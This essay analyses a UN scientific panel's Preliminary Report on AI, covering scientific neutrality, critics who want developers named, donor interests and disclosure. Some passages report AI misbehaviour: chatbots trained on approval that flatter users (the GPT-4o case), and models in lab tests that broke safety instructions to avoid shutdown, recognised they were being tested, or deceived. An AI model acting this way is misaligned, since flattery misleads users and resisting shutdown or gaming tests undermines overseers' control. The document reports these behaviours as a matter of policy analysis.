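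*Can philosophy enlighten climate* (2013), a post on the climate science blog Klimazwiebel, associates the ideal with the German sociologist Max Weber and quotes Betz's two grounds for it. The first is that in a democracy, citizens and their representatives are supposed to decide what a society values. Unelected experts who build their own values into a finding make part of that decision without telling anyone. The second is personal autonomy. A mother deciding whether her son may use a companion chatbot needs to know how it is likely to affect him. If her adviser has already mixed in a view about how much risk is acceptable, she is acting on the adviser's values and may not realise it.

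In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. contrasts the issue advocate, who uses science to argue for one course of action, with the honest broker, who sets out a range of options and leaves the choice to others. Ressa described the Panel in similar terms at the launch, saying that it gives "the evidence and the options" and that its report lays out the levers governments could use.

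Pielke also warned about stealth advocacy, in which experts promote a policy while claiming only to present the science. Ressa came close to this at the same briefing. She said that the Panel does not prescribe, but then called a move from policing individual posts to regulating the design of whole systems "the most urgent governance shift". Whether or not she is right, that ranks one policy above others. If a co-chair finds it hard to avoid prescribing in a press conference, members drafting under a deadline probably do too.

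The value-free ideal restricts the reasons for accepting a finding, but it doesn't limit what findings can be about. If good studies show that a design choice has worsened depression, Panel members can report this without relying on a moral premise. They would need a moral premise to say that the designers behaved badly. Betz's principle is therefore an argument against condemning developers, but it allows the Panel to report the effects of their choices.

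### How much evidence is enough

Many philosophers think scientists cannot keep values out of their findings in the way Betz wants. Richard Rudner set out the classic objection in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want much more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Deciding how bad a mistake would be is a value judgement, so he concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

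This is now known as the problem of inductive risk. In *Inductive risk and values in science*, Douglas (2000) extends it to earlier stages of research, with examples from studies of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Pathologists who examined the same rat liver slides counted different numbers of tumours because some slides were borderline. Counting borderline cases as tumours makes pathologists less likely to miss a carcinogen but more likely to blame a harmless chemical. This choice affects the data before anyone calculates a cancer rate.

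A panel deciding whether to publish a finding that chatbots harm teenagers can make two mistakes. If it publishes a false finding, governments may restrict a product that helps people, and developers suffer unfairly. If it withholds a true one, more teenagers come to harm. Requiring more evidence makes the first mistake rarer but the second more common, so no standard of evidence is neutral between them.

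Ressa's rule that the most contested findings need the most evidence is one such standard. It bases the amount of evidence required on how much the members disagree, whereas Rudner would base it on how serious a mistake would be. If a claim is both hotly disputed and dangerous to miss, under Ressa's rule the Panel asks for the most evidence where waiting does the most harm. In June Bengio told the General Assembly that the size of the stakes should guide decisions made without full evidence, but he was talking about government decisions and did not say how the stakes affected the Panel's choice of what to print.

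Betz replies that scientists can avoid these value judgements by stating their uncertainty openly instead of giving a definite verdict. To take an invented example, scientists assessing whether chatbots worsen depression could write that two of three studies found an effect, that all three were small, and that the cause remains uncertain. Almost nobody could reasonably doubt that sentence, so the scientists need not decide how much risk of error is acceptable. Betz's model is the IPCC, whose authors attach set terms to their findings, such as "very likely" for an outcome with a probability of at least 90%.

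Rudner anticipated part of this answer when he argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% still has to decide that the evidence for that figure is good enough. Betz can respond that she should report a range wide enough that no reasonable person would dispute it, but a range that wide may be useless to a minister. Stephen John, a philosopher at Cambridge, makes a related argument in *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*. He argues that the IPCC still has to "translate" its claims, so the objection from inductive risk applies to its work.

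For example, the Preliminary Report says that sycophantic AI, which reinforces what users already believe, "has been linked to" severe mental health incidents, including deaths. The phrase is safe because it does not claim that the AI caused them. But a minister has to decide whether to treat the link as causal, and if the scientists don't help her, she will get her advice from a company's lobbyist or a campaigner.

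Betz's reply reduces the number of value judgements in a report but does not remove them all, since somebody still has to choose which studies to describe and how wide a range to give. His defence of neutrality also creates a problem for the co-chairs, because it weakens the Panel's case for consensus. If careful wording can make a disputed finding safe to publish, a panel has less reason to wait for agreement before including it.

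### Access to data and members

If a panel accuses AI developers, they may share less information. Neither co-chair made this argument about access at the launch, but Ressa repeated its main premise, that outsiders see only what developers choose to share. Developers could also discourage employees from serving on the panel, and governments might stop nominating candidates.

The danger is real for bodies that get private access. Tanner and colleagues note that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US government, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before release. These agreements are voluntary, so testers who publicly embarrassed a company might lose access to its next model. The UN Panel has much less to lose because it relies on published research. A company could still publish less about its own products, but it would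 have to consider investors, customers and regulators, who also read what it publishes.

Members are harder to replace than documents. The four who work mainly for large American technology firms know things about building AI that outsiders don't. However, they cannot use confidential records as evidence in a public report, so if they left, the Panel would mainly lose their judgement. Government hostility has not left any seats empty so far. The United States voted against the Panel's appointment, yet *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (Desmarais, 2026) lists two American academics among the Panel's members.

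### American opposition

In February 2026, the UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its AI panel by 117 votes to 2, according to the UN's official press account, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The US delegate had asked for a recorded vote. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the remaining 72 of the UN's 193 member states cast no vote. China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour.

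The US delegate cited sovereignty and called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Ukraine's delegate supported the Panel but objected to the expert Russia nominated, citing close links to Russian institutions and a possible conflict of interest. The press account gives no reasons from Paraguay or Tunisia.

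The American delegate denied that the UN had any business in the field. She objected before the members had met or written anything, so she cannot have been complaining about a biased report. In the terms of Cash and his co-authors, she was disputing the institution's legitimacy, and careful wording in a later report could hardly answer that.

The AI Safety Report is a second case, and a useful one because the UN does not run it. The 2025 edition listed the US Department of Commerce among its backers. American officials gave feedback on drafts of the 2026 edition, but the United States declined to back the final text, while the United Kingdom, China and the European Union supported it. Bengio confirmed this when the report came out in February. He said that wider global consensus is better, though the report did not depend on American support.

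The department did not respond to a request for comment, so it is unclear whether officials disliked the content or were avoiding international commitments in general. The second explanation seems more likely. The United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before. Both editions had the same chair and avoided recommending policy, so a difference in neutrality probably does not explain the change, but the government had changed. The 2025 edition came out days after Donald Trump returned to office, and its authors had done most of the work under his predecessor.

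Neutrality did not secure US support in either case, but this does not show that neutrality is useless. Both refusals came from one government within a few weeks, and a more pointed text might have driven away others. China's vote in February is limited evidence that a neutral text can attract rivals, because it was for a list of experts who had not yet produced a report. China's support for the finished AI Safety Report is better evidence, but nobody knows whether it would have rejected a report that named developers.

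How governments use the Preliminary Report will be a better test than who voted for its authors. Early signs are mixed. According to Tanner and colleagues, some participants in the July discussion thought the report had helped the UN extend its attention from capacity-building to safety and security, while others found the Geneva talks abstract. The EU's representative in Geneva called for a credible, independent scientific baseline. The United States took part at working level through a White House adviser, who emphasised AI adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty.

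## The case for naming the companies and industries responsible

Three critics of the Preliminary Report each object to a different omission in its neutral wording. Eryk Salvaggio, who studies AI and the humanities at the University of Cambridge, argues that the UN Panel describes AI as if nobody had built it. The Manushya Foundation wants the Panel to name private ownership and the pursuit of profit as the cause of the harms. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the Panel's remedies would strengthen the companies whose power worries the Panel.

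Salvaggio wants the Panel to name a kind of actor, and the foundation wants it to name an industry. McNeil is more concerned with remedies than with naming anyone. None of them asks the Panel to blame a specific company for a particular injury.

### Four definitions of AI

Salvaggio builds his case by comparing four official definitions. The first two come from the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a set of principles that governments revised in 2023. The third comes from the EU's AI Act of 2024 and the fourth from the Preliminary Report. His quotations match the originals. The table shows the changes in wording.

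| Definition | What the system does | Objectives | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "human-defined" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| OECD, 2023 | "infers" how to generate outputs, now including "content" | "explicit or implicit" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | As in 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
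| UN Panel, 2026 | "perceive, learn and act"; "infer" how to generate outputs | Not mentioned | "varying degrees of autonomy and adaptiveness" |

In the OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system, people set the objectives and, by implication, design the system. In 2023 governments replaced "human-defined" with "explicit or implicit", according to the OECD to keep the definition technically accurate, including for generative AI. A chess program has an objective that a programmer wrote down, while a chatbot also picks up unwritten aims from its training text and from the answers that people reward. The newer wording fits the chatbot better, but it no longer indicates that people have anything to do with the objectives.

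The 2023 revision also dropped "designed to operate", so it described autonomy as a property of the system and hid the designer's choice. EU legislators restored the phrase. The verb "infers" separates AI from software that only follows rules its programmers wrote.

The UN Panel left out both the objectives and the word "designed". Its members wrote that AI systems learn from "experience represented by data", and Salvaggio objects strongly to that phrase because it presents other people's writing and pictures as the machine's own experience. He adds that no human appears in the definition. This is true of the sentences he quotes, but the next one does refer to people, though only as a source of data, when it mentions "human cultural traces" (the texts, images and code used in training).

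Salvaggio's comparison omits the important fact that the OECD and the EU define the people separately from the machine. In both versions of the Recommendation, "AI actors" are those who play an active role in a system's life, including whoever deploys or operates it, and they are answerable for its proper functioning under the OECD's accountability principle. Governments expanded that principle in 2024, after "human-defined" had been removed. The AI Act also defines a "provider", broadly the person or body that develops an AI system, two entries after "AI system" in the European Commission's *Article 3*.

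Legislators can leave people out of the definition of a machine if they give those people duties elsewhere. The Panel adapted the definition without adding one for the people involved. It mentions developers but doesn't explain who is responsible when one company trains a model, another builds an app on it and a customer modifies the app.

### The system from nowhere

Salvaggio's argument depends more on how the Panel describes harms than on its definition, since few readers study a definition closely. He calls the Panel's picture of AI "the system from nowhere", a machine that acts independently of the people who built and released it. His clearest example is the Panel's statement that chatbots "have developed sycophancy" in order to prolong conversations and create emotional attachment. The passage attributes a motive to chatbots but gives no evidence that they have one. A company, however,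 may want longer conversations because it earns more from them.

He also complains that the United Nations Panel ignores the workers who label training data and moderate content, except where it calls human-labelled data a "bottleneck", and that it treats copyright only as an obstacle to building AI. Both complaints are slightly overstated. The Panel includes data annotation in a supply chain that it lists among the evidence gaps needing further investigation, and elsewhere it asks how copyright law should adapt. But these are single lines in a long report, and neither addresses how companies treat the workers or the artists.

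Salvaggio partly blames Bengio for the wording of the definition. Bengio has warned that AI systems may act in ways their designers do not anticipate, and Salvaggio thinks such warnings focus attention on the machine and serve as free advertising for the industry. Salvaggio offers no evidence about who drafted the definition, and forty people approved it.

The report also contains the view that Salvaggio wants. He quotes one line in which the members call design and deployment decisions the "primary drivers of harm". On the same page as the sycophancy passage, they write that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable". They report that post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after its initial training, can make it up to 51% more persuasive, and that the instructions it receives can add another 27%. The members were able to write about developers' choices, but they did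 not do so consistently.

### Ownership and the business model

The Manushya Foundation accepts the Panel's evidence but objects that the Panel does not say who profits. The foundation cites the Panel's figures that the United States hosts 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and that private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025. It argues that a few firms and their shareholders therefore own most of the technology, yet the Panel discusses the result as a divide between countries. The foundation says a call-centre worker in Manila and a laid-off customer service agent in London have more in common with each other than with the shareholders of the firm whose model replaced them.

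The foundation applies the same reasoning to harm. It argues that a company that profits from keeping people talking has no internal reason to stop, so it will keep using chatbots to exploit loneliness until somebody removes the profit incentive. The foundation wants the Panel to make the ownership and business model of large technology companies its "central finding".

The foundation also says that the Panel is frightened of the word "ownership", but the Panel writes about imbalances in who "develops, defines, owns, and governs" AI systems. Its economics section lists "who owns the stack", meaning the chips, data centres and models behind AI services, among the questions that may need deeper study. The foundation is right that the Panel asks who captures the gains and never quite answers. The Panel comes close when it reports that a few sellers increasingly dominate the market for large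 AI models, and that even companies outside the industry have to pay the resulting higher prices.

The foundation is less fair about the proposed remedies. It presents age checks and restrictions on features for minors as the Panel's suggestions, but the Panel reports them as measures that regulators in richer countries are debating. The Panel also warns that banning children from generative AI would not protect adults. Its members do call for stricter testing and legal incentives for companies to develop safer systems, which they describe as "needed".

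### Remedies that may increase dependence

McNeil, a doctoral student at McMaster University in Canada, credits the Panel with confronting economic power more directly than earlier UN documents. But he sees a contradiction in its hopes for poorer countries. The Panel worries that a handful of firms control AI, but it also wants AI to spread in health, education and farming. Spreading it requires chips, data centres and expertise, which countries largely have to get from the same firms. A country could pay a local company to build a data centre and still depend on NVIDIA's chips, cloud services from Microsoft or Amazon, and OpenAI's models.

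He raises the same problem with the Global Fund on AI, which the UN Secretary-General has proposed to pool resources. If the fund relies on money, computing time or models from the dominant companies, the countries it helps will gain access to AI but not control over it.

The Preliminary Report contains more support for this argument than McNeil uses. It suggests preferential access to models and computing credits for local developers, both of which would tie those developers to a supplier. It also counts "new markets for suppliers" as an advantage of wider access to computing.

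But McNeil overstates the Panel's commitment to the fund by calling it the Panel's "proposed response". The members wrote only that it "may help". The Panel also discusses open-weight models as a partial way out of dependence, since the developer cannot take back a model that a country has already downloaded. The country would still need chips, though, and anyone who modifies the model can remove its protections against misuse.

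McNeil objects that the Panel treats countries' exclusion from the AI economy as the main problem and so recommends inclusion, when he thinks the problem is who controls that economy. Naming more companies would not answer this objection, because the Panel already identifies NVIDIA and others as dominant suppliers.

### From a missing actor to the wrong remedy

All three critics believe that a poor description of a problem leads governments to a poor solution. Their common argument has five steps.

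1. Many governments lack experts of their own and will rely on the Panel's account.
2. Officials look for a remedy in whatever that account presents as the cause.
3. The Panel often presents the system, or a lack of access to it, as the cause.
4. Officials therefore try to improve the system, educate its users or widen access.
5. Decisions by companies cause much of the harm, so it continues.

The Panel itself provides evidence for the first step. It reports that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance, and that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to follow the technology. It also supports the fifth step by calling design and deployment decisions the main causes of harm.

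The critics give no evidence for the second step, though some exists. In *Subtle linguistic cues influence perceived blame and financial liability* (2010), the psychologists Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky had people read about a restaurant fire. Some read that a woman had toppled a candle, and others that the candle had toppled. The first group blamed her more and thought she should pay more of the damages. Leaving out the person can therefore change how readers judge an event, even when the facts are the same. But the participants were members of the public judging one accident, and the result may not apply to a ministry, which has lawyers, lobbyists and other reports to consult.

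McNeil's own history of UN policy also suggests that a report's wording has limited influence on governments. An earlier UN report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, warned that a few private corporations were gathering AI capabilities. According to McNeil, governments largely left those concerns out of the Global Digital Compact.

### Two descriptions of sycophancy

The effect of wording is easiest to see with sycophancy, because how companies produce it is fairly well understood. Developers often refine a chatbot through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate its answers, and the developer trains a second program to predict those ratings, then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score highly with that program. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so agreement scores highly, and the chatbot can learn to flatter users without anyone asking for it.

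In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI explained in a post, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that this weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered people, and OpenAI withdrew it after three days, according to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*.

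OpenAI has also said that its standard tests looked good before the release and that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, though some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the checks that decide whether a model is ready included no specific test for it. The company released the model on the basis of the positive results.

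Now compare two sentences that the Panel could publish:

- "Chatbots have developed sycophancy."
- "Companies have trained chatbots on users' approval and released models that flatter people."

An official who reads only the first sentence learns that chatbots have a flaw. She might fund research into it, pay for school lessons about not trusting a chatbot's praise, or keep children away from chatbots. These measures could all do some good, but none would change the product.

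She learns about two decisions from the second sentence, and she can regulate either. She could require companies to disclose what kinds of feedback they reward in training, test for sycophancy before release, and record how they dealt with testers' warnings. She could also make it easier for injured users to sue.

In the GPT-4o case, school lessons would have left hundreds of millions of people with the same flattering model. A compulsory test might have stopped the release, since OpenAI had no such test of its own. The company's remedies also fit the second sentence better, because it promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to change its training techniques and its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives the model.

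The first sentence doesn't rule out any of this. An official who asks who can fix the chatbot will soon arrive at the developer. The Panel did so itself, moving from chatbots that "developed" sycophancy to legal incentives for companies on the next page. With the second sentence, readers could have skipped that step and known which decisions to look at.

The Manushya Foundation would go further and write that companies flatter people because they profit from long conversations. If that is right, one remedy is to change how companies earn money, for instance by restricting payment schemes that reward time spent talking. The GPT-4o case supports this explanation only weakly, because OpenAI attributes the flattery to a feedback signal that a charity or a state laboratory could also have used, with the same result. But this is OpenAI's own account, and a company has little reason to volunteer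 that money influenced its judgement.

### Behaviour that nobody intended

Salvaggio accuses the Panel of mistaking engineered behaviour, which a developer sets out to produce, for emergent behaviour, which appears during training without anyone choosing it. If much of what AI systems do is emergent, describing it without naming a human actor may be more accurate than Salvaggio allows.

Sycophancy falls somewhere between the two. OpenAI chose the reward signal, but says that qualities such as trying to be supportive can have "unintended side effects". Salvaggio partly concedes the point when he calls sycophancy a "byproduct" and writes that training "strengthened" the tendency, which implies it already existed.

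A company can, however, be responsible for harm it did not intend. If a carmaker's design error causes brakes to fail, "the brakes developed a fault" is a poor summary, even though the carmaker did not intend the failure. The same applies to a chatbot when its developer chose the reward, discussed the risk and then decided to release the model.

The objection is stronger for deception. The Panel reports that AI systems in laboratory tests have violated their safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down, and that leading models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Salvaggio answers that models did not learn to lie, and that developers gave them prompts that allowed lying as a way to reach a goal. But such a prompt does not explain why a model lies when it has other options. If researchers cannot trace the behaviour to a decision, they do not know enough to say that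 "developers trained the model to deceive".

Treating such behaviour as engineered could also lead officials to choose the wrong remedy. They might ban training models to deceive, which would not address models that deceive without such training. Or they might assume developers could switch the behaviour off, when the Panel reports that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking.

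People still decide whether to release the model. If a company knows from tests that its model sometimes deceives people and releases it anyway, the Panel can report both facts without claiming that anyone intended the deception.

### Findings and value judgements

Another objection is that the critics want scientists to pass moral judgement. Their demands can be sorted using Betz's principle, which lets the Panel report the effects of developers' choices but not condemn them. The 51% figure for persuasion is clearly allowed, because it attributes an effect to a class of decisions. Attributing this effect only to large companies would be inaccurate, because according to the Panel, almost anyone can fine-tune a small open-source model to be as persuasive as the leading ones.

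The Manushya Foundation's "central finding" combines three kinds of claim. The first, that a few firms control most of the computing power and models, is well documented. The second, that the profit motive makes chatbots more harmful, is a causal claim. The figures on concentration do not establish it, because they show who has power but not how profit affects the use of that power. Researchers could test it by comparing companion apps that earn more from longer conversations with apps that charge a flat fee. The remaining claims, that the owners do not deserve their wealth and that the UN should constrain them, are political judgements. The Panel could report the first claim more plainly and look for studies of the second, but it has no scientific basis for the political judgements.

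McNeil's criticism does not depend on a moral premise. If the Panel warns about dependence on a few suppliers and then mentions a measure that might increase it, the Panel should state that risk in the same passage, which it could do without recommending anything. McNeil also wants reforms that redistribute control over AI, but the Panel cannot propose them because it is not allowed to prescribe policy.

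Salvaggio's version is the strongest, though it needs narrowing. The definition matters less than he thinks, and not everything a model does is engineered. But where published evidence links a harmful behaviour to developers' decisions, a sentence that attributes the behaviour to the chatbot is less accurate than one that mentions the developers. On sycophancy, the members could have written that developers who reward chatbots for pleasing users make them more likely to flatter. They would not have needed confidential records, because OpenAI had published an example more than a year earlier.

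## The case for publishing disagreements and interests

Readers of the Preliminary Report cannot tell whether any member of the UN Panel proposed a sentence about developers who reward flattery, who objected to it, or whether the objector works for a company that makes chatbots. In a critique published on 8 July 2026, a week after the report came out, Tucker and four colleagues at the AI Policy Lab of Umeå University in Sweden put questions like these before any argument about the report's contents. They want the Panel itself to be accountable, which in Bovens's terms means that its members explain their judgements to people who can question them.

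The United Nations (2026) announced the report as the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI. The Umeå researchers reply that the Panel's value comes from its independence, which its members have yet to demonstrate. They object that the Panel asks readers for trust but gives them too little to check. They write that the missing details are not evidence of capture, meaning control by the interests a body is supposed to assess, and that they do not doubt the integrity of the Panel's prominent members.

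### A smoothed consensus

The members describe their task as documenting scientific "consensus and disagreements". According to Tucker and colleagues, the members instead produced a smoothed consensus, without explaining what share of the forty must agree for a view to count as consensus or what happens to a minority view.

The critics misquote the disclaimer, though. They quote it as "no member endorses every point", but the members wrote only that no member "is expected to" do so, and perhaps some do. Such disclaimers are also common. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) included one in a paper on AI assessments because the paper had so many authors, but those authors had not undertaken to record disagreement. The critics also overlook Bengio's June briefing, where he described the final sign-off and the option of a dissenting statement. But he gave no figure for a "sufficient majority", so their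 point about the threshold stands.

The United Nations Panel did report one open disagreement, between American and Danish findings on jobs, but it explained the difference away in a sentence, as "evidence that the same technology can produce different outcomes in different institutional environments". That may be right, but part of the difference may also come from comparing different people, because the American figure covers workers aged 22 to 25 and the Panel mentions no age limit for the Danish data. Readers cannot tell whether an economist on the Panel raised this possibility.

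In the passage on loss of control, the members write that the risk "grows significantly" as people give AI agents more freedom to act. They give no probability and mention nobody who doubts this, although AI researchers disagree sharply on the subject.

### Relying on evidence from developers

Tucker and colleagues object that the Panel warns about companies testing their own products but relies on similar evidence for its own claims about what AI can do. They call this evidence "developer-produced and developer-adjacent". Their examples are scores on benchmarks (standardised tests) and the estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months.

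"Developer-adjacent" is a loose term. The doubling estimate comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the benchmark chart uses data from Epoch AI, a research institute. Neither sells AI models, but METR often needs developers to give it early access, and OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that is one of the chart's three tests. The Panel reports that the top FrontierMath score rose from 19% to 88% between January 2025 and 2026. A reader would want to know that a company whose models are scored on the test also funded it.

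On the page after the chart, the members warn that models may have memorised the answers to benchmarks, and that a test on which every model does almost perfectly can no longer show which is better. But they do not connect these warnings to the tests in the chart. The second warning probably applies to one of them, GPQA Diamond, because the best models answer about 95% of its questions correctly.

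To support the idea that AI may speed up its own development, the Panel states that AI developers are "reportedly" using AI to write 75% of their new code. This evidence is weaker because outsiders cannot check the figure, and a company that is raising money has a reason to make it sound large. A developer has less to gain from reporting that its own model broke safety instructions, so such a report deserves more weight, although Salvaggio would answer that these warnings also advertise the product.

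The Panel could correct for much of this by stating beside each figure who measured it, who paid for the measurement, and whether an outsider has repeated it. Members could do this without access to company records.

### How the members chose their topics

Tucker and colleagues ask why the Panel emphasises the most advanced models and catastrophic risk, and covers the harms and inequalities of existing systems in much less depth. They note that this emphasis matches the research of some of the Panel's best-known members.

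The report is less lopsided than they suggest. Of its eight main findings, three concern the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries or unequal access to it, and two more cover disinformation and human rights. But the members say only that they focused on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, without explaining how they decided what was pressing. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told them at their first meeting that they would set priorities and establish their own working methods (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). They therefore had to choose what to cover and could have published how they chose it.

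The critics make a weaker case when they accuse the Panel of treating existing laws as unfit for advanced AI. They fear that this encourages governments to improvise, and cite a US order of June 2026 that forced Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide for 18 days. But the Panel's members write that "most instruments needed already exist", and the order came before their report.

### Donors and members' interests

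The Panel names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund built on the fortune of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. According to Tucker and colleagues, the Panel does not disclose the amounts, any conditions, or which support was money and which was in kind. For example, the members met in Madrid in April, but readers cannot tell whether Spain's support paid for that meeting.

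A donor can have influence without asking for a change in the text. If the Panel needs the same donor's money for its comprehensive report in 2027, members may avoid annoying it. The critics also find the list awkward because the Panel warns that a few rich countries and firms dominate AI, while three rich countries and a fund financed by technology wealth support its work.

The public knows more about the members' jobs than about their other interests. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists the leader of AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind, the head of a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, a research director at Meta and the chief scientist of Salesforce. Another member is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian state-controlled bank, and several members have founded companies. On 21 September 2026, the page contained short biographies of the members but not the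 declarations of interest that the United Nations requires from them.

A job title leaves out shares, consulting fees and research grants. A professor whose laboratory runs on computing time donated by a technology company may depend on that company more than a former employee who has sold her shares does. Interests can also be professional. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, so he has a stake in how seriously governments take the dangers. A full declaration would include this interest, though it does not show that he exaggerates the dangers.

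Poor disclosure can also create suspicion where none is due. In July the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, was convening an AI for Good Global Commission. Common Dreams, an American news site, reported that the commission's members included the heads of Amazon and Nvidia, with the chief executive of Salesforce as co-chair. The commission is separate from the UN Panel and planned to hold its first meeting a week after the Preliminary Report came out. But ITU staff work in the Panel's secretariat, and Salesforce's chief scientist sits on the Panel. Public declarations of interests would help readers judge whether these connections matter.

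### The Byline Times allegations

On 25 September 2026, the British newspaper Byline Times published an investigation titled *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026). It alleges that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology the Panel assesses. The newspaper also reports that the UN has acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

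A conflict of interest exists when a second interest might sway someone's judgement, even if that judgement is sound. Acknowledging conflicts would therefore not mean admitting that anyone altered a finding. A shared donor also does not mean that OpenAI or Anthropic paid the Panel. A philanthropist might fund both an AI company and a panel that studies AI for unrelated reasons, or she might fund the panel in the hope that its findings will favour her investment.

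To tell these cases apart, readers would need to know which donor supported whom, how much it gave, whether it still had a stake in the company, and which members worked on the relevant findings. Tucker and colleagues had asked for most of this information in July. If the UN had published it then, readers could have used it to check Ahmed's allegations.

### Disclosure at other international bodies

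The Umeå researchers compare the Panel with three other bodies. The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the European Union, puts its experts' individual disclosure forms in a searchable database. The World Health Organization (WHO) discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. IPCC authors disclose their interests in confidence, and a standing committee reviews the disclosures.

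A patient who suspects that an expert favours a drug company can look the expert up in the European database, but someone with a similar suspicion about an IPCC author has to trust the committee. Tucker and colleagues want the UN Panel to follow the European example. Publishing declarations of interests intrudes on members' privacy, and some good candidates may refuse to fill them in. But the UN had more than 2,600 applicants for 40 seats, so it could probably still find enough good members if a few candidates withdrew.

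Secrecy can create suspicion even when nobody has done anything wrong. During the swine flu pandemic of 2009 and 2010, WHO kept the names of its emergency committee members secret. In 2010 the *BMJ*, a medical journal, reported that experts who had helped write WHO's earlier pandemic guidance had taken money from makers of flu drugs. After about a year of suspicion, an independent review found no direct evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions, but it criticised WHO for keeping the names secret.

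Disclosure alone may not be enough, however. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of a jar of coins. Each person received a suggestion from an adviser who had seen the jar up close, and some advisers earned more if the guess was high. When those advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated even more, and the people guessing did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Scientists who negotiate with colleagues for months are in a different position, but the experiment supports rules on what members with a conflict of interest may do, as well as what they must disclose.

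### Five recommendations

Tucker and colleagues propose five changes:

1. Publish the method for reaching conclusions, including how members assess evidence, choose priorities and treat minority views, and what threshold counts as consensus.
2. Publish meeting summaries, records of deliberation, submitted evidence and responses to experts' comments.
3. Where members disagree, present the competing views and the basis for each, and use set terms for the strength of the evidence.
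4. Publish all members' interests and the amounts and conditions of donations. Create a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on recusal, under which a member steps aside from work that affects her interests.
5. Pay for the Panel from pooled or ring-fenced funds, so that no government's money corresponds to a particular output, and separate the scientific work from the secretariat.

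The members could adopt the first three themselves. The critics address the other two to governments and the UN Secretariat.

If the member from Google DeepMind recused herself from every finding about advanced models, the Panel would lose much of the knowledge for which the UN chose her. A milder rule, similar to the Oxford proposal for experts with industry ties, would let her answer questions but not draft or vote.

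The last recommendation concerns ODET, the UN office that coordinates the secretariat and has policy aims of its own. Guterres explained in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight* that ODET was one of three UN bodies that reviewed the candidates. No evidence has emerged that its staff steered a finding, but because the office helps choose the experts and then runs their support, it has more opportunities to do so than if it only handled logistics.

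The critics disclosed interests too. Virginia Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, and grants from the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation support work at the critics' laboratory. The editors of Tech Policy Press, which published the critique, added that they had received money from the Omidyar Network. The disclosure does not mention *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference* (Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, 2025), in which Dignum and Tucker also advised the UN on the Panel's design. It gives no amounts either, so it falls short of what the critics ask of the Panel. An opinion article needs less scrutiny than a report to 193 governments, and none of these connections makes the argument wrong. But readers can see from them that Dignum had reasons to want the Panel to exist and perhaps to want it to work differently.

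### Ways to show disagreement

Suppose again that some members want to publish the invented finding about chatbot developers and teenage depression, and others have doubts.

Panel members could attach a calibrated confidence term to the finding, as IPCC authors do. IPCC authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement across it as low, medium or high, then combine the two into a confidence level from very low to very high. The Panel might print the finding with "medium confidence (limited evidence, high agreement)". A minister would learn that the studies point the same way but are few, without learning who had doubts or why. Members who disagreed about the label could also settle on "medium" merely to end the argument.

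Where studies give different numbers, the Panel could print the estimates side by side, with each study's method, length and user ages. This would work well for jobs and depression rates, but it is less useful when members accept the same numbers and disagree about the cause.

A signed minority statement can deal with that problem. Four members might write that depressed teenagers may simply talk to chatbots more, and that none of the studies rules this out. Readers could then see the reason for the doubt, and researchers would know which study to run next. But signing may expose members to pressure from an employer or a government, and not all of the Panel's members can safely contradict their governments. In such cases, the Panel could publish the number of dissenters and their reasons without their names.

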